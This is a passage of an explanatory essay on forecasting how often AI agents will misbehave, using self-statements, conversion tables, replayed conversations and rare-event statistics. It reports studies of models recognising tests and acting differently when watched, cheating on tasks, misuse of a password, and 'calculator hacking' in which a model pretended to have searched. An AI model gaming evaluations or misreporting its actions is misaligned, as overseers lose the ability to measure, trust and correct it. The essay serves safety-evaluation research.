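A thousand answers measure what the model states very precisely, but nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the gap between its statements and its behaviour, which the answers don't measure. Data from more earlier models would narrow the interval only a little. With forty of them it would still be about ±20 points, and it can't shrink much further while the gap varies this much between models.

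Running the new model in the actual situation is more effective than correcting its statement. At a rate of 24 per cent, twenty runs have a standard error of about 9.5 points, slightly less than the 10.5 points of the corrected statement, which also requires a record of ten models. Correcting the statement is therefore useful mainly for situations that the developer can't run, or can run only a few times.

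Even there, the statement has to give a better forecast than the earlier models' average rate. If those models' measured rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, forecasting the average would give an interval of ±19 points, narrower than the interval based on the statement. If the standard deviation were 20 points, forecasting the average would give an interval of ±47 points, and using the statement would halve that interval.

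### Why the correction might carry over, and why it might not

AI developers have better data on outcomes than market researchers. They can get the outcomes of hundreds of trials the same day, whereas someone forecasting car sales may wait a year. They also have complete logs of what the agent did, so they don't have to rely on its memory, as pollsters rely on people's memory when they ask whether they voted.

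Developers can also test a new model in real past situations, which market researchers can't do with shoppers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply.

Successive models also often share much of their training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest using the measured behaviour of a similar model when direct measurement is impossible.

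But developers train their models' statements as well as their behaviour. Suppose one version of the agent states a 15 per cent chance of trying the password and tries it in 34 per cent of runs. Further training teaches the next version to describe itself as more careful, so it states a 5 per cent chance but still tries the password in 34 per cent of runs. The corrected forecast falls from 34 to 24 per cent although the agent's behaviour has not changed. When researchers retrained models that had deliberately been made harmful, the models' stated intentions similarly improved much more than their behaviour.

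The interval also assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the first ten. This may not hold, because developers change their training in response to the last model's faults. Pollsters likewise change their methods after a bad miss, which is one reason why subtracting the last polling error usually fails. The ten models may also not be independent. If they belong to three families and the members of each family behave almost identically, the effective sample size is closer to 3 than to 10, and the interval widens to about ±50 points.

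### When a model recognises the test

The conversion table forecasts how the agent will behave in tests. This forecast is a good guide to its behaviour with customers only if the agent acts the same way in both settings, and many models can tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions often revealed that a transcript came from a test.

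That measures what a model can detect when asked. While doing the work, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs on tests of its conduct, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models it covers distinguish internally between tests and real use. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explained why it didn't publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and the company suspected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

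A model that recognises it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six models respected warnings during programming work. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and the cases that prompted the wrong guess may also have been harder.

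One model seems to have reacted in the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the experimenter gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. A developer who had tested only the older model would have expected the line to reduce cheating by 4 points, but it reduced the newer model's cheating by 27. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the post describes them as very tentative.

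The size of the effect also depends on the behaviour. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Compliance with the rule differed by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model, between runs that mentioned possible monitoring and runs that ruled it out. About a quarter of the variation came from particular combinations of model and value. Some of this variation may be due to wording, because the researchers worded the rule differently for each value. Even so, a single correction seems unlikely to work for all models and acts.

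Some researchers have altered a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful responses sometimes became more common, according to Tim Hua. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results in *Evaluation Awareness*. The rates measured with recognition suppressed can't simply be treated as rates in real use, because the intervention may change other things too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering open models in this way made them safer on prompts that resembled real use and less safe on prompts that resembled tests.

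That study recommends pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one written like a test and the other like an ordinary request. The developer can use them to estimate a second gap, between behaviour in tests and in use, and include both the gap and its error in the forecast. Suppose this gap averages zero across earlier models, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and is independent of the first gap. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points, and the interval for the new agent widens from 0–48 per cent to about 0–58 per cent.

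The second gap probably won't stay constant either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Acts that have never been seen

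A conversion table can't help with an act that no earlier model has committed. Every measured rate is zero, so the table converts every answer to zero, whether the new model states 0 per cent or 5. The developer has to rely on trials of the new model. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no acts in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the rate:

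95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

| Runs without the act | Upper limit | Acts per million runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Three hundred clean runs sound reassuring, but they are compatible with 10,000 violations in a million uses. The runs must also be independent. If the 300 consist of ten situations repeated thirty times, and the model either always or never acts in a given situation, the developer really has ten trials. The limit is then about 26 per cent. (The shortcut gives 30, because it is less accurate for small n.)

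A clean result is weaker evidence still when the model recognises the tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage by three Anthropic models. The models couldn't reliably tell real tasks run through the test software from the originals, but they still recognised the safety scenarios as tests to some extent. The 3/n limit applies to behaviour in those scenarios, and extending it to real research requires assuming that recognition made no difference.

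Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare acts. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one task in 1,000 gives the agent access to another person's password, and the agent can misuse a password only in those tasks. If the developer runs 3,000 such tasks and sees no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 0.1 per cent of those tasks, or one in a million of all tasks. Reaching the same limit with ordinary tasks would take three million runs.

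This works only if she knows where to look. Trials with a model that had no way to use the password, or lacked the skill to find it, can't show how a later model that can do both will behave. New kinds of misbehaviour can also appear without warning. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI encountered "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A table of known faults would not have included this. Williams and colleagues say an automated search through simulated conversations would have found it before release, but they ran that search afterwards.

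### Forecasts that do not rely on the model's word

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, compared a model's forecasts about itself with several alternatives for predicting whether further training on a particular dataset would make the model worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive or more inclined to flatter. They trained 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, each with 200 multiple-choice questions that the model answered 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if it increased significantly and by more than harmless training would normally cause.

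The five most capable models and nine of the datasets were held out for testing, so every test case combined a new model with new data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. The table shows how well each forecaster separated those 95 from the rest. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the failure got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

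| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.45 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on past cases | 0.68 |
| How often that kind of failure emerged in earlier training runs | 0.71 |
| Leading models, shown what happened to weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Fitted formula with four inputs | 0.80 |

The models forecast their own changes slightly worse than chance. This may be poor evidence about self-knowledge, because they were weaker than the leading models, and even the leading models did badly. The task also differs from an ordinary self-report because it involves predicting how training will change a model rather than what the model would do now.

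Chen and colleagues found that results from weaker models trained on the same data helped every leading model they tested with them. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table they supplied, which supports the advice to measure a closely related model.

The best forecaster was a logistic regression fitted to the twelve less capable models. Two of its four inputs were ratings by an AI system, which read the dataset and judged how strongly it encouraged the failure in question and misbehaviour in general. The other two were how often that failure had emerged before and the model's own rate of it before training. The regression's Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always predicting the base rate of 22 per cent. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same inputs without the formula, its AUROC of 0.785 was almost as good as the regression's, but its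 Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the base rate. It could rank the cases but could not assign them accurate probabilities, which is what a conversion table is for.

Three of the formula's four inputs are the same for every model, so it mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is. This seriously limits its use to the developer with one particular agent. The formula also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used its signals to remove suspect training examples, most models did better on those questions, but long conversations with one of the models showed no clear benefit.

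Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use, and fixed the forecasts before looking at what it did after release. One rival method worked like a conversion table. It used the relationship between earlier models' results on difficult prompts and their rates of misbehaviour in real use to make forecasts for GPT-5.4. Replaying conversations gave better forecasts for six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered.

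Predictions from the replays were not clearly better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. They did best where behaviour had changed, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations when the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimated that a perfect simulation would have left no error larger than a factor of about 2.5.

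Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay, but outsiders can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.
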